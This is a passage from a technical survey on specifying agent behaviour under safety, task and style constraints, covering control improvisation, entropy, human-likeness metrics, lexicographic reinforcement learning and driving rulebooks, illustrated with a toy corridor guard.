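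Fremont and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time when deterministic automata express both rules. With nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next states, the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Several paths through such an automaton can represent the same sequence, so the number of paths can exceed the number of sequences.

### Variety that an observer can see

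Under the limit ρ, two sequences count as different even if nobody could tell them apart. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) describes a security robot that can go through either of two rooms. There are a million paths through the large room and a thousand through the small one. If the robot picks evenly among all the paths, each path has a probability below one in a million. But an intruder needs to know only the room, and the robot enters the large one 99.9% of the time.

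They therefore give each sequence a label, such as the room, and limit both the probability of each label and the probability of each sequence among those with the same label. They also replace the soft rule with a limit on expected cost, because under a rule such as "the cost is at most 5 in 90% of runs", a route that costs 6 counts the same as one that costs 100,000.

A greedy method finds the solution that takes the least time on average. Suppose each leg to A takes one minute, each leg to B takes two, and players notice only where the patrol ends. The designer wants each ending to occur in 40% to 60% of runs, and no single patrol to make up more than half the runs with its ending.

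1. Within each ending, give the fastest patrols as much probability as the limits allow. For patrols that end at A, this means ABA and BAA, which take 4 minutes each. For those that end at B, it means AAB, at 4 minutes, and one of the 5-minute patrols, for an average of 4.5.
2. Give the faster ending as much probability as the limits allow. With 60% ending at A, the average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 4.2 minutes.

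A guard that always took one of the fastest patrols would need 4 minutes, so this amount of variety adds 12 seconds per patrol. The calculation is useful only if the labels are well chosen, which requires knowing what players notice.

### Adding an opponent

So far the guard has chosen the whole sequence, but in most games somebody else also acts. In *Reactive Control Improvisation*, Fremont and Seshia (2018) let an improviser and an opponent take turns, and require all three conditions to hold whatever the opponent does. The opponent may be able to rule out most of the sequences in I, so Fremont and Seshia replace the number of sequences with the *width*, the number of different sequences that the improviser can keep possible against any opponent. A program computes the width backwards from the end, adding the widths of the options where the improviser moves and taking the smallest where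 the opponent moves.

Suppose an opponent chooses the second leg of the three-leg patrol, perhaps by making a noise at one of the posts. If the guard starts with A and the opponent sends it to A again, only AAB is left. If the opponent sends it to B, two patrols are left. The width after A is the smaller of these numbers, 1. The width after B is also 1, so I has a width of 2 and A has a width of 1. The feasibility conditions are the same as before, except that width replaces size. The guard can now start with A 75% of the time only if ρ is at least 0.75, because the opponent can turn every such start into AAB.

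Games with more options leave plenty of room for variety. In one test, a drone on a 7 × 7 grid had to visit four places within 30 moves without hitting a hostile drone. In at least 75% of runs, it also had to avoid visiting any of the four places twice. The program found a controller for which no sequence of moves had a probability above 2.2 × 10⁻¹². Fremont and Seshia also show that some problems of this kind have a solution only if the improviser remembers earlier moves. For rules given as deterministic automata, the computation still takes polynomial time. For LTL formulas it is much harder, but requiring randomness doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class than finding any winning strategy of limited length.

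### Entropy in random environments

A limit on the probability of each trace can fail if the environment behaves randomly. The cautious guard always goes left at cell 2 and right at cells 0 and 1, but slips vary its runs so much that its most likely trace, (2, left, 1, right, 3), has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It therefore satisfies ρ = 0.1, even though all the variety comes from slips in the corridor. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues construct an environment in which every policy produces a certain path with probability 1/n and no path with a higher probability. Every policy then meets any limit of 1/n or above, and no policy can meet a lower one.

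They use *causal entropy* instead, which measures how unpredictable the agent's own choices are. The entropy of each decision is −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a), where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a given everything that has happened so far. It is 0 bits for a fixed choice and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The causal entropy is the sum of these entropies over a run, averaged over runs. The direct and cautious guards both score 0. The wavering guard tosses a fair coin each time it is in cell 2, which happens 1.8 times per run on average, so it scores 1.8 bits.

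The designer now sets a minimum entropy in place of ρ. To find the best trade between entropy and success, the program maximises

w × (probability of success) + entropy,

here with natural logarithms, and searches for the right weight w. If one action always succeeds and another always fails, the best policy picks the good one with probability eʷ/(1 + eʷ). With w = 0 it succeeds half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit. With w = 2 it succeeds 88% of the time and has 0.53 bits left. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues extend the method to environments that contain both chance and an opponent, and tested it on drones delivering parcels on grids of up to 7 × 7 cells. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the model.

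Like ρ, entropy counts differences that nobody can see. In cell 0, "left" and "stay" have the same effect because the wall stops the guard. A guard that chose between them at random would gain one bit of entropy on every visit but look no different.

### Imitating a household's lamps

Akkaya and colleagues used control improvisation to make an empty house look lived in. Their data came from a British home, where meters recorded the power used by a kitchen light, a living-room lamp and a bedroom lamp every minute for 100 days.

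They trained an *explicit-duration hidden Markov model* on these readings. It has eight hidden states, one for each combination of lamps that are on. When the model enters a state, it draws a duration of up to 12 hours, stays that long, then draws the next state. An ordinary Markov chain would redraw its state every minute, which is a poor match for how people use lamps. The model has separate probabilities for each hour of the day, so it can reflect heavier use of the kitchen in the evening. When the data had no example of leaving a state at a certain hour, mostly early in the morning, the researchers made the model switch all the lamps off.

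The hard rule was to produce only sequences that the learned model considers possible. Two lamps never switched in the same minute in the data, for example, so they never do in the imitation. The soft rules limited power use in each of the 24 hours to one standard deviation above that hour's average. The household itself stayed within these limits in 89.2% of the samples. For each hour h, the PCTL formula requires that, with at least a given probability,

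G(hour = h → power used so far this hour ≤ limit for h).

To check this, the researchers turned the model into a Markov chain whose states record the lamps, the minutes left before the next switch, the time of day and, as a monitor, the power used since the hour began. The model checker PRISM then computed the probability of meeting each hour's limit.

The uncorrected model did about as well as the household in most hours, but clearly differed in some. Akkaya and colleagues tried two corrections:

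- The *duration correction* removed all durations above 60 minutes in the peak hours, 7 to 9 and 17 to 21, and rescaled the remaining probabilities.
- The *transition correction* was applied on top of this. It reduced the probability of switching to four states with high power use in the same hours and in hours 4 and 5, and made switching everything off correspondingly more likely.

The duration correction raised the probability of meeting the limit in every hour except 9, 21 and 22. Shorter durations mean more switches, and in those hours the model tended to switch to states that use a lot of power. Adding the transition correction gave the highest probability of the three versions in every hour.

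The researchers then generated 100 sequences of 20 days with each version. Average power use followed the household's daily pattern in all three. The version with only the duration correction still varied too much between hours 9 and 12, but adding the transition correction fixed this. Plots of single days looked like the real ones, though with less light in the corrected versions. No one tested whether observers, such as burglars, could tell the generated days from real ones.

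The transition correction also shows how a limit can defeat the purpose of imitation. Akkaya and colleagues note that repeating the correction for every state and hour eventually leaves the house dark all day. This would meet every power limit but would not be a believable imitation, so the researchers have to stop early, and they have no formula for deciding when.

The requirement for variety had hardly any effect in this study, and the realistic variety came from the learned model. Akkaya and colleagues point out that the probability of any one sequence approaches zero as sequences get longer, so their model meets any limit ρ if it runs for long enough. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object that this makes the requirement trivial. For example, suppose a timer switches one lamp on at 18:59, 19:00 or 19:01, chosen at random each evening. Over 20 days it has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, equally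 likely sequences, so it satisfies a limit of one in a billion, but someone watching would realise within a week that the lamp was on a timer.

### Distances between recordings

A lamp controlled by coin tosses behaves in a varied way, but it isn't lifelike. To require likeness to human play, a designer needs a measure of the distance between the distribution of an agent's runs and that of people's runs.

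Guo and colleagues, who trained simulated robot hands on segments of human movement, used two distances to compare agents with people. *Dynamic time warping* compares two runs after stretching or compressing their timing for the best match, so a slow run can still resemble a fast one. The researchers averaged this distance over every pairing of an agent's run with a person's run. The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a heap of sand. They applied both distances to states and to actions, then rescaled the results. A score of 1 means the agent is as close to the human recordings as those recordings are to each other, and 0 means it is as far from them as an agent that acts at random.

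Averaging over pairs can hide a lack of variety. Suppose half of all people pass a pillar one metre to the left of its centre and half one metre to the right. Two people's paths then differ by 0 or 2 metres, which is 1 on average. An agent that always walks straight into the pillar also differs from everybody by 1 metre, so it gets a perfect score. Its Wasserstein distance from the human paths is 1 metre, because every one of its paths would have to move by a metre to match them, while an agent that went left and right equally often would have a distance of 0.

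In the door task, human segments raised the time-warping score for states from −0.06 to 0.76 for an agent trained with the RLPD algorithm, while its success rate fell only from 96% to 93%. In the hammer task, with human segments, an agent trained with another algorithm, IQL, scored 0.92 for the likeness of its actions to human ones but never drove in the nail. A high score therefore doesn't show that the agent succeeds, and the designer has to require success separately.

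The comparison also used little human data. There were 25 recordings per task, and the researchers kept a tenth of them (two or three) for testing. Luqman and colleagues used the same four distances and number of recordings in their follow-up, and took the values for seven of their ten agents from the earlier study.

### Playstyle distance

Two players can end up in different places because of luck, which makes whole runs hard to compare. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2021) instead compares what players do in the same situation. A neural network sorts game screens into about a million discrete states. For every state that both players have visited at least twice, the method computes the Wasserstein distance between their actions there. The *playstyle distance* is the average of these distances, with more weight on states the players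 visit often.

They tested whether the distance could match new recordings to the right player:

| Game | Players to tell apart | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing (TORCS) | 25 programmed styles | 70% | 4% |
| Racing (RGSK), use of boosters | 6 people | 93% | 17% |
| Racing (RGSK), three other habits | 6 people | over 99% | 17% |
| Seven Atari games | 20 trained agents | 80–99% | 5% |

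These are good results for a method that doesn't need anyone to define the styles. However, the participants were told to keep to one style throughout, which real players don't do. The test also only identifies the nearest known player, so it returns a match even when no player is close. Lin and colleagues leave the question of whether an agent acts like a human to future work.

For that question, comparing only shared states leaves a serious gap. If an agent walks into a corner where no person goes and spins there, the spinning doesn't affect its playstyle distance. If the players share no states, the distance is undefined. A designer who uses this measure should therefore also limit how much time the agent spends in states that no person has visited. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin's later dissertation, extends the measure to quantify how diverse a set of strategies is.

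### Discriminators

A *discriminator* is a classifier trained to tell people's runs from an agent's. Its accuracy gives a lower bound on the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two distributions of runs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If half the runs come from each side, the best possible discriminator is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2. A discriminator that is right 75% of the time on new runs therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.5.

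A discriminator can't prove that the distance is small, because a better one might exist. The direct and wavering guards have a distance of 0.5. The best discriminator labels a guard "wavering" if it has gone left and "direct" otherwise, and is right 75% of the time. A discriminator that uses only how the run ends is right 50.5% of the time, since the two guards burn almost equally often (10% and 9.1%). Someone who relied on it would conclude that the guards behave alike. Training an agent against a single discriminator has the same weakness, so a sensible check is to train a new discriminator afterwards on features the first one didn't have.

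### Penalties for leaving a human-like policy

A designer can also train a policy π_H to imitate people and then penalise the agent for departing from it. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work by Fujii and colleagues that penalised actions identified as non-human. A common penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_H(a)),

summed over the decisions in a run. If the imitating policy never takes an action, the divergence is infinite for any agent that does, so the penalty then acts as a ban.

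Unlike a discriminator, this penalty can be used to prove that two distributions are close. The environment's probabilities cancel out, so the expected sum of the penalty over a run equals the KL divergence between the two distributions of whole runs. Pinsker's inequality then gives TV ≤ √(KL/2), where TV is the total variation distance. If the expected sum is 0.02, the distance is at most 0.1, and even a perfect judge who sees one run can correctly identify whether the agent or the imitating policy produced it at most 55% of the time.

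Small differences add up over a run, however. Suppose π_H goes right at some junction 60% of the time and the agent 70%. The divergence is 0.022 per decision, too small for anyone to tell the two apart from one turn. After 100 such decisions, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, and a judge who counts the turns would be right about 85% of the time. A larger problem is that the guarantee only covers how close the agent is to π_H, the policy that imitates people. If π_H imitates them poorly, the agent can meet the guarantee and still not play like a person.

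### What a sample of human play can establish

Every claim that an agent plays like people rests on a limited number of recordings. Suppose people choose with equal probability among all billion or so valid patrols of 30 legs, while an agent chooses with equal probability among a randomly selected half of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.5. But in 25 runs of each, all 50 patrols will almost certainly be different, as they would be if the agent played exactly like people, so no test on those runs can distinguish the two cases. Repeated patrols would begin to reveal the difference only after tens of thousands of runs.

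A chosen feature is much easier to check. For a yes-or-no feature, such as "the patrol starts with A", Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error, at 95% confidence, for how often it occurs in human play. The margin is 27 percentage points with 25 human runs and 4 points with 1,000. With three runs, about as many as Guo and colleagues kept for testing, it is 78 points. Checking more features widens the margin only slightly. With 1,000 runs, a margin of 6 points covers 100 features at once. The agent's own rates also have a margin of error, but a studio can make it tiny by running the agent more often.

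A designer can therefore certify that an agent matches people on a long list of features, if the list is fixed before anyone looks at the results. But a spectator may notice a feature that isn't on the list, which the certificate doesn't cover. The calculation also treats runs as independent. For any habit that differs mainly from person to person, eighty games by eight people, as in Ho and colleagues' study, are closer to a sample of eight, so recording more players helps the studio more than recording more games by the same players.

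## When safety, task and style conflict

A designer might want the guard to never risk the lava, never reverse direction, and have some chance of reaching the coin. The ban on reversing covers the whole run, so once the guard has moved left it may not move right, or vice versa, no matter how long it pauses in between.

Any two of these demands are easy to meet:

| Guard | Lava risk | Chance of missing the coin | Average reversals per run |
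|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (always goes right) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cautious (paces until it slips onto the coin) | 0 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Standing (always stays) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No guard can meet the safety, task and style requirements together. The guard can reach the coin only by moving right, and moving right from cell 2 risks the lava, so it has to move right from cell 1. But it starts at cell 2 and can get to cell 1 only by moving left, so moving right afterwards is a reversal, which violates the style requirement.

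The figure of 19.2 comes from counting the cautious guard's trips left and back. Each trip ends on the coin with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.099, so the guard needs 10.1 trips on average. It turns round once during each trip and once between trips.

### The pause loophole

The designer could relax the style rule to allow at most one reversal in any four consecutive actions, as in the section on monitors. The cautious guard breaks this rule by moving left, right, left. It can comply by pausing once between moves, as in left, stay, right, stay, left. Any four consecutive actions then contain only two moves, and so at most one reversal.

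This guard meets all three demands, but it is slower than before and looks just as absurd. In an average run it makes 21.1 moves and 20.1 pauses, or about 41 actions, and it still turns round 19 times.

The ban on lava risk causes the pacing, so a safety rule can by itself produce behaviour that no spectator would believe. The pauses show that an agent can game a style rule like any other. The designer disliked the pointless pacing, but the rule measures only the time between reversals, so a longer window would lead to longer pauses.

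A cap on reversals per run closes this loophole, because pausing doesn't lower the count. With a cap of one, the guard steps back, steps forward, and then stays where it is unless it has slipped onto the coin. It gets the coin in only 9.9% of runs, but it may well be the most natural of the safe guards.

A game designer can also remove the conflict by adding a railing between the coin and the lava, which would stop the overshoot. When the environment is fixed, someone has to decide which requirement to relax.

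### Strict ranking

The simplest decision is to rank the demands. A policy is *lexicographically optimal* if it is best on the first objective, best on the second among the policies that are best on the first, and so on, much as a dictionary compares first letters before second letters. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define this with a tolerance εᵢ for each objective. Starting from the set Π₀ of all policies, each objective in turn narrows the set:

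Πᵢ = {π in Πᵢ₋₁ : the best value of Jᵢ in Πᵢ₋₁ exceeds Jᵢ(π) by at most εᵢ}.

Suppose safety means a low lava risk, task a high chance of the coin, and style few reversals. With zero tolerance, the six possible orders lead to these guards:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Task first, in either order after that | cautious |
| Safety, task, style | cautious |
| Safety, style, task | standing |
| Style, safety, task | standing |
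| Style, task, safety | direct |

None of the orders gives a compromise, because a lower-ranked objective can only break ties. Tolerances allow one. If the designer ranks safety, task and style in that order and accepts a loss of 0.05 on each of the first two, the guard can burn in 5% of runs and turn around roughly half as often.

Setting a limit on how unsafe an agent may be requires choosing a number in advance, and an agent within the limit has no reason to become safer. Ranking the objectives requires no such number, so Skalse and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows how safe an agent can be.

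Skalse and colleagues compared three algorithms that rank objectives by priority with constrained algorithms. In a large grid with unsafe squares and random pushes, one of the three ranking agents was the safest but earned no reward. The other two earned the most and were about as safe as most of the other agents. In a simulated intersection with dense traffic, every agent crashed about as often as one acting at random, but the agents still got better at reaching their destination. The researchers call this failing gracefully, though most people would want a real car to stop if it couldn't drive safely.

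A designer could try to imitate a ranking with a huge penalty. In the corridor, any lava penalty above 201.1 works, but we know that number only because we solved the corridor. *LPPG-RL* (2025) notes that extreme weights set by hand don't guarantee that the higher priorities hold, and proposes an algorithm that enforces the ranking for continuous movement. Learning a ranking directly is also hard. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that the few earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees, because the recursive equation behind most reinforcement learning doesn't apply to such tasks. Some of these methods could fail to reach the goal.

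In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent only on recorded data, so it can't do damage while learning. The first stage minimises safety costs, in order of importance if there are several. The second stage fine-tunes the same network for reward, using a Lagrangian multiplier to keep the cost within a budget. They report fewer violations and better task performance than constrained methods. But the second stage may let the cost rise to the budget's limit, so the method is closer to a constraint than to a strict ranking of safety above reward. Both stages also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If the recordings came from people, this would also act as a crude style requirement.

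Another way to put safety first is to filter the actions of a finished policy, but this can stop the agent from completing its task. In a flight test by So and colleagues, one such filter kept a small drone safe but made it fail the rest of its specification. Their own filter allows an action only if the agent can still satisfy the whole formula afterward. This solves the problem when some policy satisfies the whole formula, but the guard has no such policy.

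### Rulebooks

A full ranking forces the designer to order every pair of rules, even pairs nobody has an opinion about. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) allow a partial ranking in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed this approach for self-driving cars at nuTonomy, and list "appearing natural" among the things a car's specification has to cover.

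A *rule* here is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0, the degree of violation. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. If the priority order ranks every pair of rules, this comparison is again the lexicographic order.

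We can apply the same definition to the guards by treating the averages in the first table as violations. Suppose the designer ranks the lava rule above the other two and doesn't rank the coin and reversal rules against each other. The cautious and standing guards both beat the direct guard, because the lava rule outranks any rule on which they do worse. Neither beats the other, since one turns round and the other misses the coin. The rulebook therefore rules out the direct guard, but whoever builds the character still has to choose between the other two.

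In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments with a car's planning software, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead while the car was moving at 9.5 metres per second. It could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 9.5²/(2 × 3.5) = 12.9 metres to stop, and the vehicles were moving towards it. When all collisions counted the same, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there. In a second experiment, the car overtook a parked vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary if clearance ranked above lane keeping, and squeezed past inside the lane if the ranking was reversed.

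The company's software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 in about a dozen priority groups, including rules such as "do not scare farm animals". They put human safety at the top and leave the other priorities open for discussion. Engineers write the highest-priority rules by hand, while the car can learn some of the lower-priority ones from local drivers.

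Even comfort doesn't always come last. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. The benchmark formalises 19 driving rules, and the paper reports that its rulebooks agree well with people's judgements of driving. A run's *error value* is the sum of the weights of the rules it violates, where a rule with m lower-priority rules has weight 2ᵐ. In a full ranking of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together, whose weights add up to 7.

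Weighting rules by priority can rank single runs correctly but fail when errors are averaged over many runs. Suppose touching lava has a weight of 4, missing the coin 2 and any reversal 1. The direct guard touches lava and misses the coin in a tenth of its runs, so its average error is 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6. The cautious guard only reverses, but it does so in every run, so its average error is 1. An agent trained to minimise average error would therefore act like the direct guard, even though avoiding lava has the highest priority. The average is a weighted sum of the probabilities of breaking each rule, so frequent minor violations can outweigh rare serious ones. To preserve the priorities, the designer has to rank these probabilities instead.

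Some conflicts arise only because the agent doesn't look far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck. The car can obey every rule until it nears a traffic sign, but by then it can't avoid breaking a rule. An agent that had learned to anticipate the sign would not have started to overtake.

### Style as a preference among safe runs

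The methods so far treat style as one more rule. It can instead be a preference among runs that are already safe. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with *weighted signal temporal logic*, in which each part of a formula has a positive weight. The robustness of "φ and ψ" becomes

min(w₁ · ρ(φ), w₂ · ρ(ψ)),

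and the weights enter the other operators in the same way.

Suppose the formula requires a car to keep its distance from a pedestrian and stay below a speed limit. Run A has 1 metre and 6 km/h to spare, and run B has 3 metres and 2 km/h. Each run's score is its smaller weighted margin, so with equal weights A scores 1 and B scores 2. If the distance has a weight of 4, A scores 4 and ranks above B, which still scores 2. A run that exceeds the speed limit has a negative score whatever the weights are, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. Designers can therefore use the weights to express preferences among safe runs, but no choice of weights ranks an unsafe run above a safe one.

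Karagulle and colleagues had eight people compare 50 pairs of simulated runs at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. All the runs obeyed the traffic rules. For each person, a program tried 1,000 random sets of weights and chose from those that matched the person's answers well. On pairs not used to choose the weights, the program predicted 77.0% of choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. Two standard preference-learning methods predicted 75.7% and 76.7% at the stop sign, and 88.4% and 88.7% at the crossing.

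The difference was much larger when the researchers paired safe runs with unsafe ones, using one participant's answers. The weighted formula chose the safe run every time, as it is guaranteed to do. The standard methods, which had been trained without any unsafe runs, chose it in 40% and 31% of cases. After training on 50 safe–unsafe pairs, they rose to 87% and 100%, but with no guarantee for other pairs.

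*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) replaced random search with exact optimisation. Logarithms turn the products of weights and margins into sums, which makes the problem linear apart from some yes-or-no choices. In a test with a simulated robot and five pairs of paths, reversing a single answer changed the path the robot took.

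Karagulle and colleagues also learned to rank Formula 1 drivers from their lap data, training on three Monza races and testing on the 2025 race. With retired cars included, the formula ordered 85.3% of the pairs in the test race correctly. A version without the part about lap times did better on the training races, at 90.2%, but got only 64.7% right in the test. The weights can't make up for what the formula leaves out, and the researchers list the need for an expert to write the formula as the method's main limitation.

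Asking people which behavior they prefer also doesn't help when every safe option they are shown is bad. The pacing guard and its pausing variant are both absurd characters. Someone has to think of including the guard that tries once and then stands still before people can choose it.

### The least relaxation

A designer can also keep all the requirements but relax them as little as possible. If no policy satisfies g₁(π) ≤ 0, …, gₖ(π) ≤ 0, the designer gives each requirement a *slack* sᵢ ≥ 0, then finds the policy and slacks that minimise the total penalty on the slacks, subject to gᵢ(π) ≤ sᵢ for every i.

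Suppose the guard must get the coin in at least half its runs. If the designer relaxes only the style rule, the guard needs seven trips, since 1 − 0.901⁷ is 52%, and the designer has to allow 13 reversals per run. If the designer relaxes only the safety rule, the guard can go right in five runs out of nine and stand still in the others, with a lava risk of 5.6%. Which relaxation is smaller depends on how many reversals are as bad as one percentage point of lava risk. The designer has to set that number before the method can find the best compromise.

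*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that penalizes rule violations with weights that differ by orders of magnitude. The controller plans a car's next three seconds ten times per second. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), and only the physical limits on steering, acceleration and speed are hard constraints. It also records how far it relaxed each rule, so an engineer can check afterwards.

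The shape of the penalty also affects whether the car commits small violations. If breaking a rule by an amount s gains 10s elsewhere, a linear penalty of 1,000s makes s = 0 the best choice. With a quadratic penalty of 1,000s², the best choice is s = 10/2,000 = 0.005, and a higher weight shrinks this violation but never brings it to zero. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose the quadratic form because their solver handled it more reliably, and they accept that the car may slightly violate even safety rules. They describe the result as a bias towards the right priorities, not a ranking. All rules in a tier also share one slack at each step, so once the car has to break one of them, it can break the others by the same amount without adding to the penalty.

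### Where style resembles safety

Safety and style constraints are mathematically the same. A monitor for reversals works like a monitor for lava, wrong labels make either one unreliable, and either kind of constraint can make the task impossible. Some style faults are also like accidents in that one is enough to cause failure. If a character runs into a wall for ten seconds, it stops being believable, and good behaviour afterwards won't undo that.

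Unlike safety violations, most style faults do no harm in small numbers, and an agent with none can look wrong. A single fall into the lava ends the run, but a person might make a needless change of direction, and a guard that never makes one may look mechanical. Safety limits usually set only an upper bound on faults, whereas many style limits also need a lower bound.

Whether an agent has broken a style rule depends more on the observer than whether it has broken a safety rule. A guard's manner may seem odd to only some viewers, whereas lava burns it regardless of who is watching. For *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of driving styles, a human auditor checked 240 one-minute clips against their automatic labels. Excluding clips the auditor was unsure about, agreement was 93% overall and 100% for slowing before a curve. It was 84% for keeping a large distance from the car ahead, the most subjective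 label, and the auditor was unsure about 5 of the 30 clips. The labels also depend on percentiles, so what counts as a large distance depends on how the other drivers in the data behave. Safety also involves judgement, as in the choice between two collisions, but people rarely disagree about whether a collision happened.

Hajieghrary and colleagues ran their controller on 150 recorded traffic scenes and compared it with a replay of the human driver. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points lower than the replay's, though on three of those rules it was 2 to 3 points lower. On two rules that measure closeness to the recording, its compliance was 10.1 points lower. A controller can therefore drive well without closely imitating a person, which is a good reason to leave likeness out of a car's score. For a game character that has to pass as human, likeness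 is part of the task, although closeness to one recording is still a poor measure of it.

The standard for style can also shift as observers learn, whereas a hazard such as lava is equally dangerous on every visit. A guard that pauses before turning may seem thoughtful the first time, but by the tenth a player will know exactly when it is going to move. The tests with human judges described earlier used short clips, so they wouldn't detect this. A studio would have to test the character on people who have already played against it for hours.

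### Whether style belongs among the hard constraints

One reason to keep style out of the hard constraints is that every hard rule removes options the agent may need in an emergency. If the lava began to spread towards a guard walking right, a "never reverse" rule would forbid its only escape.

Weighted logic gives a less obvious reason to keep style out of the formula. Its guarantee covers only the formula as a whole, so it doesn't protect safety separately once the formula includes style. Suppose one run ends in the lava, with a safety margin of −0.5 and a style margin of 2. Another avoids the lava, with a safety margin of 0.5, but breaks the style rule, with a margin of −1. With equal weights, each run's score is its lower margin, so the run that ends in the lava scores −0.5 and ranks above the safe run, which scores −1. This can't happen if the formula contains only safety rules and style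 enters only through people's preferences.

One reason to make style a hard constraint is that it may have no influence as the lowest-ranked objective. There it would only break ties, and exact ties are rare in a large game. A hard rule is also easier to check, and a shield can enforce it. And some style rules protect people, such as the rule about which way ships should turn.

Safety does not have to come first in a game, because the lava harms no real person. A studio may reasonably prefer a guard that occasionally burns to one that paces for 41 actions, and so rank the style rule above the lava rule. The case for ranking safety above style is much stronger for a car or a robot that works near people.

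One sensible approach is to set hard rules against only the few glaring faults, such as pushing against a wall, and to suspend even those rules when obeying them would put someone in danger. Habits that people also have, such as turning back or glancing away, are better specified as rates or as preferences among safe runs. The guard's pacing falls between the two. A person might turn back once but not 19 times, so a cap on turns per run suits it better than a ban or an average.
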